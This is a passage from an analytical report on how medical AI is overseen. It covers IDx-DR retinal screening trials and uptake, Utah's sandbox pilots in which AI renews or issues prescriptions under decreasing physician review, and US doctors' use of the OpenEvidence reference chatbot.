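The software gave no result for another 33 people, about 4% of those with a usable expert grading, and ten of them had more than mild disease. Clinics are supposed to retest such patients or refer them to an eye doctor, so any disease should still be diagnosed after an unusable image if the patient goes to the follow-up visit.

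For comparison, Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%. Those studies involved different patients, so the comparison only suggests that the software does better. IDx, the company Abràmoff led, funded the trial.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

Before the trial, the company and the FDA discussed performance targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. To succeed, the trial had only to rule out statistically a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, which it did comfortably. The best estimate of sensitivity was above the 85% target, but the true figure could still be below it, because the confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%.

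Fixing the thresholds beforehand mattered because if a company picks the balance between missed cases and false alarms after seeing the results, its software will look better than it would on new patients. IDx locked the software before the trial, and an outside contractor withheld the images and results from the company until the data were final.

Insurers and medical societies could therefore judge IDx-DR on a result that its maker had little chance to adjust. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports that the American Diabetes Association cited the evidence for the system's safety and efficacy when it first supported autonomous AI in its 2020 standards of care. It is not known whether the association would have accepted a less strictly controlled trial.

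### What replaced a reader for each case

The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, limits the software to adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and to one model of camera. Such a narrow task is easier to test, but it leaves other diseases undetected. In the trial, the software gave a negative result to six of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. An eye doctor might have noticed the enlargement, but a patient with a negative result may see no reason to visit one.

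Follow-up provides a second safeguard. An eye doctor examines people with positive results before any treatment, so a false alarm is unlikely to cause serious harm. For missed cases, the FDA relied on the slow course of the disease, which leaves time for later tests to detect it. The agency also expected some patients to have their usual yearly examination with an eye doctor, but this is a weak safeguard for a product meant mainly to reach people who skip those examinations.

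The FDA also required a protocol specifying which software changes would need a new submission, so that the company could not freely replace the version that had passed the trial.

Liability normally gives doctors a reason to check an AI's output. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, reports that the manufacturer, rather than the clinicians, assumes contractual liability, and calls this exceptional. The arrangement provides much of the clarity on liability that doctors wanted in the American Medical Association's survey. But a contract between a company and a clinic can't stop a patient from suing the clinic. It can only settle who pays, and it protects the clinic only if the company is able to pay.

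In January 2021 the test received its own billing code, 92229, which clinics use to claim payment from insurers. By then, the organisation behind HEDIS, a set of quality measures for US health plans, had also agreed to count autonomous AI tests as completed eye examinations. Both changes give clinics a financial reason to offer the test, though neither helps catch errors.

### Trials of completed examinations and clinic productivity

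*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* describes a randomised trial at a US children's diabetes centre. All 81 patients aged 8 to 21 who were offered the AI test during their visit completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of the 83 patients who received a referral and education.

The AI group could have the examination on the spot, which makes the 100% figure less surprising. Taking the photographs there and sending them to a human reader elsewhere might have worked just as well, but the trial did not test this. The trial is therefore strong evidence for testing patients where they already are, but not for removing the human reader.

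The AI flagged 25 of the 81 patients, and 16 of those (64%) later saw an eye doctor. *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop* gives the prevalence of retinopathy as 9% in young people with type 2 diabetes and 5% in those with type 1, so many of the 25 were probably false alarms. The software was authorised for adults.

*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports a trial in Rwanda that came closer to testing the effect of the human reader. Researchers randomly assigned 275 patients whom an AI had marked for referral to receive either the AI's result immediately or advice after a human had graded their images. In the immediate group, 51.5% attended the referral, compared with 39.6% in the other group. Speed probably explains the difference, so a human who answered within minutes might have achieved the same result. But where readers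 are scarce, human review involves waiting, and here fewer patients reached a doctor because of it.

Autonomous screening can also save specialists time by reducing the number of patients with healthy eyes they see. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) found that such screening raised productivity in Bangladesh. Some of the researchers worked for Digital Diagnostics.

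### Use in the United States

Despite this evidence, American clinics have used the test very little. Hutton (2024), in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, reports an analysis of records from 62 US healthcare organisations. Between 2021 and 2023, 154,136 patients with diabetes had some form of eye imaging, and 3,440 of them (2.2%) had the AI test. The rate of AI testing was almost unchanged, at 58.0 per 100,000 patients with diabetes in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023.

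These records miss tests done elsewhere, but insurance claims also show low use. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, July 2026) counted 14,133 uses of AI services among 16 million adults between 2018 and 2023. Of these, 10,575 were analyses of heart scans, so at most 3,558 were eye tests. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* ranks AI eye screening among the five most used AI services in Medicare over the same period, but behind one that reached almost 40,000 people.

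All three analyses stop at 2023. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have LumineticsCore, but that figure doesn't measure how many patients they test.

### Payment, equipment, workflow or trust

Payment is the most common explanation for the low use of AI screening. *Clinicians are under-utilizing this AI-based DR screening system* (Eyes On Eyecare, 2025) gives a national rate of $40.28 per test in 2023 (Manatt gives $45.75). A clinic must use that payment to recover the cost of a camera and of connecting the software to its records. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) reports that AI screening cut the cost per diagnosed case by about 52%, but most of the saving went to patients and their caregivers rather than to the clinic that buys the camera.

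Cost can't be the whole explanation, because remote screening with human readers also needs a camera and an operator, and it pays less ($29.14 when a physician interprets the images and $17.35 when other staff do). Yet Hutton reports that the use of human readers rose by 185% between 2021 and 2023, while remote imaging of all kinds grew by 90%. If that total covers the same billing codes, human and AI reading were about equally common in 2021, and by 2023 clinics used human readers more than two and a half times as often as AI.

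This is the best evidence here that a human reader helps uptake, but it is indirect. Clinics may have preferred human readers because they trusted them more, or because they already worked with them, could use more kinds of camera or didn't have to pay for AI software. *Implementation Mapping of the Collaborative University of California Teleophthalmology Initiative (CUTI)* describes human-read programmes on four campuses. They examined 7,450 patients in 2022, more than twice as many as had the AI test over three years in Hutton's figures, but all four campuses were unsure whether they could sustain the programme financially.

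More than 80% of the patients who had the AI test were in the South, compared with 40% of those who had other imaging. Almost half of the AI test patients were Black, compared with about a quarter of the other group. The regional difference suggests that local decisions affected where the test was used, and a few large health systems may account for much of the national total.

Developers have worked on equipment and workflow. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes Digital Diagnostics' test of a version of its system with a cheaper handheld camera. The maker of Aeye-DS, another of the three systems with FDA clearance, has expanded a link that lets clinicians order the test and see the result in Epic's record software, according to Retinal Physician's *DR Screening Integrated Into Epic EMR*. If use rises sharply after these changes, distrust of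 unreviewed AI was probably not the main obstacle.

### Google's retinal system in Thailand

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists when Google tried its own system there. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, who could take weeks to reply. The software could in principle answer within ten minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*.

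The software rejected more than a fifth of the images because they fell below a set quality, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. Slow internet connections also delayed uploads. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only ten in the first two hours.

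The contrast with the 4% failure rate in the IDx-DR trial suggests that failure rates depend heavily on working conditions. American clinics can have the same problem. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reports that in Philadelphia, photographs from primary-care sites were three times as likely to be unusable as those from eye clinics.

The nurses complained mostly about delays and unnecessary referrals. Some welcomed the AI as support for their own judgement, because doctors tended to dismiss their readings. "They don't believe us," one said. Emma Beede, who led the fieldwork, told MIT Technology Review that patients cared more about their experience than about whether an AI or a person read their images.

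Google's team responded by having eye specialists review the images the software couldn't read, along with the patients' records, instead of automatically referring those patients (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This human review spared patients needless journeys.

A larger study of the system overlapped with the fieldwork and covered 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, published in 2022, reports an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease. Patients got their results in real time, and specialists also read every image as a safety measure. The problems that had frustrated the nurses continued despite this human check. Poor lighting and weak connections still disrupted the work, according to Retinal Physician, and the share of rejected images ranged from 8% to 39%.

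### Oversight before and after the diagnosis

A regulator, a leading diabetes association, and public and private insurers all accepted IDx-DR without requiring a person to review each result, which shows that institutions do not always require such review to accept a medical AI. For oversight, they relied on a controlled trial beforehand and on eye doctors to examine the people it flagged. The case is much weaker evidence of acceptance by clinics, which mostly left the test unused while human-read screening grew.

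Patients and practitioners may also want more human oversight than the institutions required. Retinal Physician cites surveys in England and in poorer settings that found support for AI in eye screening as long as humans still oversaw it. Oversight need not mean that a person reads every image. In the model that researchers have evaluated for England, human graders check every case the AI flags and a random 10% of those it clears. The best of eight systems tested there would remove about 77% of screenings from the graders' queue.

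In the United States, the FDA's special controls for diabetic eye screening software cover testing, training, labelling and later changes, but they don't require anyone to routinely recheck negative results. The eye doctor who examines flagged patients will discover false alarms but not missed cases.

One good trial result does not make such checks unnecessary. When researchers ran seven retinal systems on the same images from US veterans, sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. Sampling negative results would also be far more informative here than in breast screening, where 1,000 cleared mammograms would probably contain no missed cancer. At the error rate in the IDx-DR trial, 1,000 negative results would include about 43 people with more than mild disease, so a clinic network could notice if the software began to miss more.

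## Utah's pilots of AI prescribing

Utah lets companies test AI that renews or writes prescriptions, and doctors review fewer of its decisions as a test goes on. Utah gathers most of its evidence on these systems after launch, at first while a doctor still approves each prescription. IDx-DR, by contrast, had to pass a trial with fixed thresholds before clinics could use it.

### The regulatory sandbox

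A regulatory sandbox allows a company to test a product that existing rules might forbid, for a limited time and on agreed conditions. Utah's legislature set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run one. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can relax a rule only if the agency that regulates the field also signs the agreement. For medicine, that agency is usually the state's Division of Professional Licensing. The first term lasts at most 12 months, the state can end it at any time, and taking part is not a state endorsement.

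Prescription renewals were the first clinical use the office authorised. Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors, signed an agreement in October 2025, and the state announced the pilot in January 2026. State law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but the division agreed not to take action against Doctronic for letting its software authorise renewals.

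Doctronic justified the pilot by saying that almost every county in Utah is short of primary care doctors and that patients who can't renew a prescription in time may stop their treatment. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, co-founder Matt Pavelle said that difficulty getting a prescription explains about 30% of the failure to take medicines as prescribed. His figure includes patients who can't afford the drug, whom a faster renewal wouldn't help.

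### How Doctronic renews a prescription

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title, sets out this procedure:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her current medicine.
2. The software checks Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, for a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule.
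3. The chatbot asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. If the case fits clinical guidelines, the software authorises a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends it to a pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI.
5. If the case is complex, conflicting or worrying, the software passes it to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for one.

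Doctronic's software can renew about 190 common medicines, including drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It can't start a treatment or change a dose. The list excludes controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. The company charged $4 per renewal at launch, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

### From every case to a sample

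Published accounts of the pilot's phases disagree. Fierce Healthcare, for example, describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases. The agreement provides for much more review at that point:

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

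Doctors approve each renewal in advance only during phase one, so the software moves from level A2 to A3 when phase two begins. In phase three, a dangerous renewal would have at most a 10% chance of appearing in the monthly sample.

The state later changed the condition for leaving phase one, so that each group of medicines now moves on separately once it reaches 250 prescriptions and the office approves. This fixes a weakness in the original rule, under which the first 250 patients might have included many people on blood-pressure drugs and only a few on blood thinners. But the new threshold is measured in prescriptions, whereas the one in the signed agreement was measured in patients. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many users return almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine, so 250 prescriptions could come from far fewer than 250 people.

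Doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July 2026, and Doctronic expected to move to automated renewals soon, according to the Associated Press report *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (ABC News, 2026). The pilot's first term ended in October. As of early December, neither the state nor Doctronic appears to have announced an extension or a move to phase two.

### The first five months

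In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months, all from phase one. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, for instance because the patient needed new lab work. The first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information for the rest, which a second doctor then reviewed. The first or second doctor found renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals.

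Out of 100 requests, the AI would therefore recommend 72 renewals. The first doctor would accept about 66 of them, the second would accept about four more, and about two would remain in doubt.

The 97% agreement rate is biased in the AI's favor because it counts a second doctor's opinion only where the first had disagreed with the AI. Second opinions could therefore raise the rate but not lower it. The second doctor sided with the AI in about two-thirds of these cases, so doctors evidently differ about what a safe renewal requires. A second doctor might also have questioned some renewals that the first had approved.

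Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, although the state has begun an independent review. Fierce Healthcare also calls the sample small.

Reviewers judged 31% of the clinical escalations overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The state's office welcomed the caution and wrote that "we aren't rushing" to reduce it. Tuning would spare some patients a needless wait. But escalation becomes a more important safeguard as doctors review fewer cases, and results from the current software may not hold for a version that approves more renewals. IDx avoided this problem by locking its software before the trial. Utah could similarly return a medicine group to phase one after a major change to the software.

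An earlier status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers roughly the first three months. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. In cases where its software and doctors disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about convenience, such as service in several languages and at any hour.

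### What agreement with doctors proves

The agreement rate shows that doctors seldom considered the AI's recommendations premature. This is useful evidence, since a tool that often renewed drugs against obvious medical advice would have scored poorly, but it is weaker evidence that the renewals were safe.

The reviewing doctors judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI didn't ask about a symptom, or the patient didn't mention a new diagnosis, the doctor could miss it too. The doctors could also see the AI's recommendation as they judged, so automation bias could have raised their agreement with it.

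A high agreement rate is also easy to achieve when most requests are routine. If 95 of 100 patients can safely renew their medicine, software that approved everyone would agree with a perfect doctor 95% of the time but miss all five patients who needed help. The most important measure is how often the AI recognises those five, which the overall agreement rate can hide.

How often Doctronic's AI agrees with clinicians depends heavily on what counts as agreement. In the company's earlier study of 500 urgent-care visits, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Either many different diagnoses led to the same treatment or the standard for matching plans was lenient. The study also covered urgent care, which is a different task from renewing long-term prescriptions.

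Phase one had no serious incidents, but this is weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone, because a doctor could stop a bad renewal before it reached the patient. The number of dangerous recommendations that doctors stopped is more informative. For a stronger test, independent doctors could question a sample of patients without seeing the AI's answer, and researchers could then follow those patients' health.

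### How much a clean record can show

If doctors review 100 recommendations and find none that would cause serious harm, the true rate of such recommendations could still plausibly be as high as about 3%. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 100 would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%.

This is an example of the rule of three. If none of *n* sampled cases is harmful, the true rate of harm could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level.

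| Reviewed cases without serious harm | Highest plausible rate | Harmful cases per 10,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |

The first row gives the number of patients in the first stage of Utah's acne pilot. The second row covers Doctronic's original first phase, and the third covers its first two phases together. The rates are upper limits, and the true rates may be far lower. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, doctors would need about 3,000 cases without serious harm.

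The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and that reviewers recognise every harmful recommendation. Several renewals for the same patient aren't independent, and reviewers who check recommendations only nominally may miss harmful ones. A few hundred cases can therefore expose a bad system but can't show that a good one rarely causes serious harm. That may be enough for acne creams, where the worst likely outcome is mild, but it is much less reassuring for blood thinners.

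### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board argued in its letter that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without this reassessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

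The board also objected that it had learned of the pilot only after launch. Alan Smith, its chair, told the Associated Press that the state's message was essentially "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it." Smith spoke only for himself, but 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that the pilot was already operating safely because a licensed physician still reviewed every renewal. They added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. They invited the board to review the pilot's data and future proposals.

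The state's reply answered only part of the board's objection. Human review of every case was a good reason not to stop phase one. But the board was objecting to renewals without a clinician's judgement, and the pilot was designed to end the review of every case and find out how much human oversight could be removed.

Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not recent kidney tests or a doctor's note to stop a drug. The office acknowledged that such information matters most for chronic disease, which is what the pilot treats. It still recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and ask those who declined why.

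The office argued mainly that a strict requirement would limit access to care, since by one estimate about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also noted that Utah pharmacists may already give some emergency refills without a prescriber's approval. That comparison has limits, because a pharmacist may know the patient and a single emergency supply differs from repeated renewals.

The office also argued that the pilot already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memorandum, it proposed requiring blood tests for patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, or any of three drugs that prevent clots, all four of which were on the list. Full records would presumably help most with drugs like these.

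The state has since removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, which treats headaches. It also formed a joint working group with the board. The dispute therefore gave doctors more influence over the pilots but did not stop them.

### Malpractice cover for an AI prescriber

Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician. But the state found in its memorandum that the company's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the denial and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot.

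According to the office's published answers, companies in the prescribing pilots must now carry insurance for harm from AI or show that they can pay for it themselves. They may not broadly disclaim liability, and patients can still sue. These rules address the concern that American doctors ranked highest in the American Medical Association's survey, although insurance does not prevent harm.

Each prescription also carries a licensed physician's name, but in Doctronic's case this provides less accountability than it appears to. The licensing division agreed not to discipline a doctor whose only involvement is being the named prescriber for renewals that the AI authorises. A patient could still sue that doctor, but the regulator has given up its usual means of holding the doctor responsible for the prescription. Michelle Mello, in a commentary described by TechTarget, also found the contract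 unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries.

### Federal law and the American Medical Association

Utah can waive only its own rules. States license the people who practise medicine, while the FDA regulates medical devices. Software that decides whether to renew a prescription resembles both a practitioner and a device. Doctronic considers its AI part of medical practice. Its executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

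The FDA declined to comment when the pilot became public in January 2026, describing the matter as outside its remit. Lowell Schiller, the FDA's former chief counsel, said the agency might defer to the state or later require the company to comply with federal rules. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the law professor Sara Gerke asked, about the acne pilot, whether federal law allows anyone but a licensed human to prescribe. If the FDA or a court decides that federal law does not, Utah's agreements will not protect the companies.

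John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, warned in January that using AI without a physician's input poses serious risks. He later argued that AI should not practise medicine alone and that, if it does, it should meet the same high standards as people. "I don't think they can meet that burden," he said, quoted in HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

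Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, is more open to AI prescribing but wants a licensing system for it, which he compares to the years of testing that doctors go through. Every company would have to pass the same examination before treating patients, instead of negotiating its own conditions with a state.

### The October 2026 pilots

Utah had already signed a second agreement on prescription renewals in March 2026, with Legion Health, for a limited set of psychiatric drugs. In October it announced three more clinical pilots. One of them, from Nolla Health, goes beyond renewals by having AI issue first-time prescriptions. An adult with acne scans her face with an app and enters her medical history. The software scores the acne and chooses from eight creams and gels.

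Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the review in each pilot. Combined with HealthDay's report and the state's published answers, it gives these terms:

| | Nolla Health | August AI | Expect Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Prescribes acne creams and gels | Renews existing drugs for chronic conditions | Drafts pelvic-floor exercise plans for women |
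| Review at first | Two physicians check each prescription | A licensed prescriber checks each renewal | A physical therapist checks each plan |
| Before oversight is reduced | At least 95% agreement, no missed "hard stops" and state approval | Benchmarks met and written state approval | Benchmarks met and written state approval |
| Status in early October | Open to patients | Not started | Not started |

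A hard stop is a fact that must halt the AI, such as pregnancy, severe acne or an age under 18. Requiring the AI to stop in these cases addresses the weakness of a simple agreement rate, because software that approved everyone would fail. But this test reveals little if few ineligible patients apply. If ten apply and the AI stops all ten, it could still plausibly miss up to about a quarter of such patients in the long run.

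Meeting the 95% threshold also depends on how the state counts agreement. Doctronic's agreement rate would be 91% if only the first doctor's opinion counted, but 97% if either doctor's approval were enough. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations before the pilot, so a stricter count could put it below the threshold.

For Nolla's first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before it goes out. HealthDay reports that physicians then review the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly, after they go out, whereas ASCO AI in Oncology describes a second stage of 500 patients with daily reviews. In the final stage, physicians check at least 10% each month. According to the state, a severe adverse event in a pilot of this kind pauses the AI's independent decisions and returns every case to human review.

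Nolla was the first company to meet with the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and the board chose the physician who oversees the prescription reviews. This makes Nolla's oversight easier for outsiders to trust than Doctronic's, for which the company's own doctors supplied the evidence. HealthDay reports a board-chosen physician only for Nolla.

The state's working group with the board now gives feedback on clinical proposals in general. Fox 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026) reports that Utah has also recruited outside organisations, including the Coalition for Health AI and a Stanford research centre, to judge whether products meet its standards of evidence. These evaluators advise the state, which makes the decisions. August AI's pilot includes third-party evaluation, and the state plans to require outside vetting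 of new proposals.

It isn't clear that these changes have persuaded the board. Bill Hamilton, a physician on the board, told Fox 13 that the working group does not amount to blanket approval of the pilots. If doctors object less to Nolla than to Doctronic, the reason may be the drugs as much as the oversight, since the side effects of acne creams are mostly redness, dryness or peeling. August AI, whose list of about 148 drugs for chronic conditions resembles Doctronic's, will provide a better comparison once it starts.

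## Chatbots and reference assistants that doctors adopted themselves

Hundreds of thousands of American doctors have started using AI advice, often without asking even their own hospital, whereas companies in Utah's prescribing pilots had to sign an agreement with the state before their AI could treat anyone. The most popular tool built for doctors is OpenEvidence, a chatbot that searches medical journals and guidelines, summarises what it finds and links to its sources. Doctors also consult general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which, like OpenEvidence, only give advice (level A1).

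### What doctors ask

One doctor used OpenEvidence to find out whether a patient's dangerously low potassium was a normal side effect of a medicine. Another used it to confirm that a suspected spinal fracture needed a CT scan and not an X-ray. Both examples come from an NBC News report summarised in Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors*.

The best evidence on typical use is a study published in JAMA in October 2026. Vishal Patel, Anupam Jena and colleagues analysed 271 million questions that 952,008 US clinicians had asked OpenEvidence since January 2024. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, 51.9% of the questions concerned clinical decisions. Physicians asked more about treatment and management (33.1%) than about diagnosis (13.9%), although most experiments on doctors and AI test diagnosis.

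TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that about 70% of surgeons' questions and 73% of anaesthesiologists' questions were on topics outside their specialty. As at Penda's clinics, doctors may get the most help from the advice on topics where they are least able to spot its mistakes.

Doctors seem to use general chatbots differently from reference assistants. Adam Rodman, a physician who worked on the GPT-4 trial by Goh and colleagues, told Spichak (2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*) that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model for a second opinion. The two uses can overlap. A self-described sceptic in Mississippi told The New York Times that he began by asking OpenEvidence factual questions and now treats it as "a thought partner". Doctors can't check an opinion on a puzzling case against a published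 table, as they can a drug dose.

### Company claims and usage records

OpenEvidence told NBC that about 65% of US doctors had used it in almost 27 million clinical encounters in April 2026 alone, according to beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*. Mint puts the number at roughly 650,000 US physicians. The JAMA study counted only 556,200 physicians over two and a half years, although a total for that period should be at least as high as the company's figure for one month. The company may have included people whom the researchers excluded or classified differently.

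The study found 703,265 active users in June 2026, including nurse practitioners and physician assistants, up from 355 in January 2024. Physicians make up 58% of all users. If their share was the same in June, about 410,000 physicians, or roughly 41% of US doctors, used OpenEvidence that month. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 physicians by Offcall, a career information service, 45% used it, nearly triple the share who used ChatGPT, according to The New York Times' *Have a Thorny Medical Question?* (2026). It is therefore plausible that around half of American doctors use OpenEvidence regularly, but 65% looks high.

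The company also seems to count questions, rather than patients, as "encounters." Active users asked an average of 39.5 questions each in June, or about 28 million in total. A doctor may ask several questions about one patient, or ask one while studying for an exam.

The JAMA study is not fully independent, since OpenEvidence supplied the data and three of its employees were co-authors. The journal's publisher also licenses its articles to the platform, as the AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* discloses. Still, computer records of use are better evidence than doctors' recollections, and they show that by 2026 about 90% of one month's users returned the next month.

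Doctors can widely adopt an AI tool and still make most decisions without it. A doctor who sees 400 patients a month (20 a day for 20 days) and asks the tool 40 questions consults it about at most one patient in ten. As with the button version of AI Consult, doctors mostly use an optional tool when they already have doubts.

In the randomised NOHARM study, one group of physicians could use any tool they liked on clinical cases. OpenEvidence (2026) announced that these physicians used its product in 22.3% of responses, more than all other external chatbots combined (19.8%). On those figures, they used no external chatbot in at least 57.9% of responses.

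### Why uptake was so fast

Jena contrasts this growth with that of electronic health records, which spread slowly until the government intervened. The most obvious difference is that OpenEvidence is free to doctors who verify their credentials. Hospitals usually pay around $500 per user for UpToDate, an established medical reference, after legal and budget reviews, according to Sacra's *Free access bypasses hospital procurement*, a piece of investment research. OpenEvidence's core product also works without patients' records, so a doctor could start using it without involving the hospital's IT department.

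At a meeting in 2025, executives at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, learned from OpenEvidence that a third of their 9,000 doctors already used its tool regularly, according to *Have a thorny medical question?* (Lohr, 2026). Using a tool without approval is not necessarily misconduct, since doctors also consult textbooks without asking permission. Unlike with a textbook, however, doctors can enter a patient's details into the tool. OpenEvidence says it complies with federal privacy law, but MaineHealth, another health system, advises its doctors not to enter protected health information.

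The tool also fits into doctors' existing work. It is much quicker to consult than MYCIN was, and it doesn't interrupt them as sepsis alerts can. Doctors choose when to ask and can ignore the answer. The citations also reassure some users. The Mississippi sceptic was won over because he understood that the answers came only from high-quality, peer-reviewed work.

Adoption may also be easier because the doctor is already responsible for the decision, so nobody has to settle who is liable for an AI that acts alone. US regulators also leave some advisory software outside their device rules. This explanation is plausible but untested. Doctors got the price, convenience and control all at once, so the growth figures can't be used to separate their effects.

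### Accuracy of the answers

Two studies from June 2026 compared OpenEvidence with general models and reached opposite conclusions. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did better than both OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI. For part of the study, three of 12 physicians rated each answer to a set of 100 real questions. Spichak reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, because they had asked for access to its software for their own medical AI and been refused. Oermann stands by the study and its disclosures.

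In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 real questions without knowing which system had written them. For accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence's answer about 25 percentage points more often than the answer from its rival, which was GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.8.

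OpenEvidence ran that survey, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed it. The researchers, who have no affiliation with the company, fixed the analysis in advance and released the questions and answers. OpenEvidence had its largest lead on source quality, but physicians in the main analysis rated this without seeing the answers' citations. The pattern was similar among physicians who did see them. Raters spent a median of about two minutes on each comparison, so the accuracy ratings reflect specialists' quick judgements.

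The studies may disagree partly because their questions came from different tools. Doctors had put the NYU questions to a hospital's version of ChatGPT and the other study's questions to OpenEvidence. In each study, the kind of tool they had originally used did better, possibly because doctors take different problems to different tools. OpenEvidence also led on questions from HealthBench, a separate benchmark, but by a smaller margin (14 points for accuracy).

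Neither study measured what happened to patients. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves outcomes. Rodman replied that nobody expects a reference work to do that. His comparison fits looking up a dose better than getting a second opinion, which he uses general models for.

### Citations and who checks them

OpenEvidence's references are almost always real. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) checked all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence gave in reply to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. The study did not test whether the references supported the answers. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early evaluations, found errors of interpretation even where the citations were accurate.

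General models have done much worse when asked for references from the research literature. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports tests on rare diseases in which Claude Opus 4.6 cited 577 papers. Of these, 15% were clinically relevant, 79% were real but unrelated, and 6% did not exist. Rare diseases are a hard test, and the researchers were presenting a rival system of their own.

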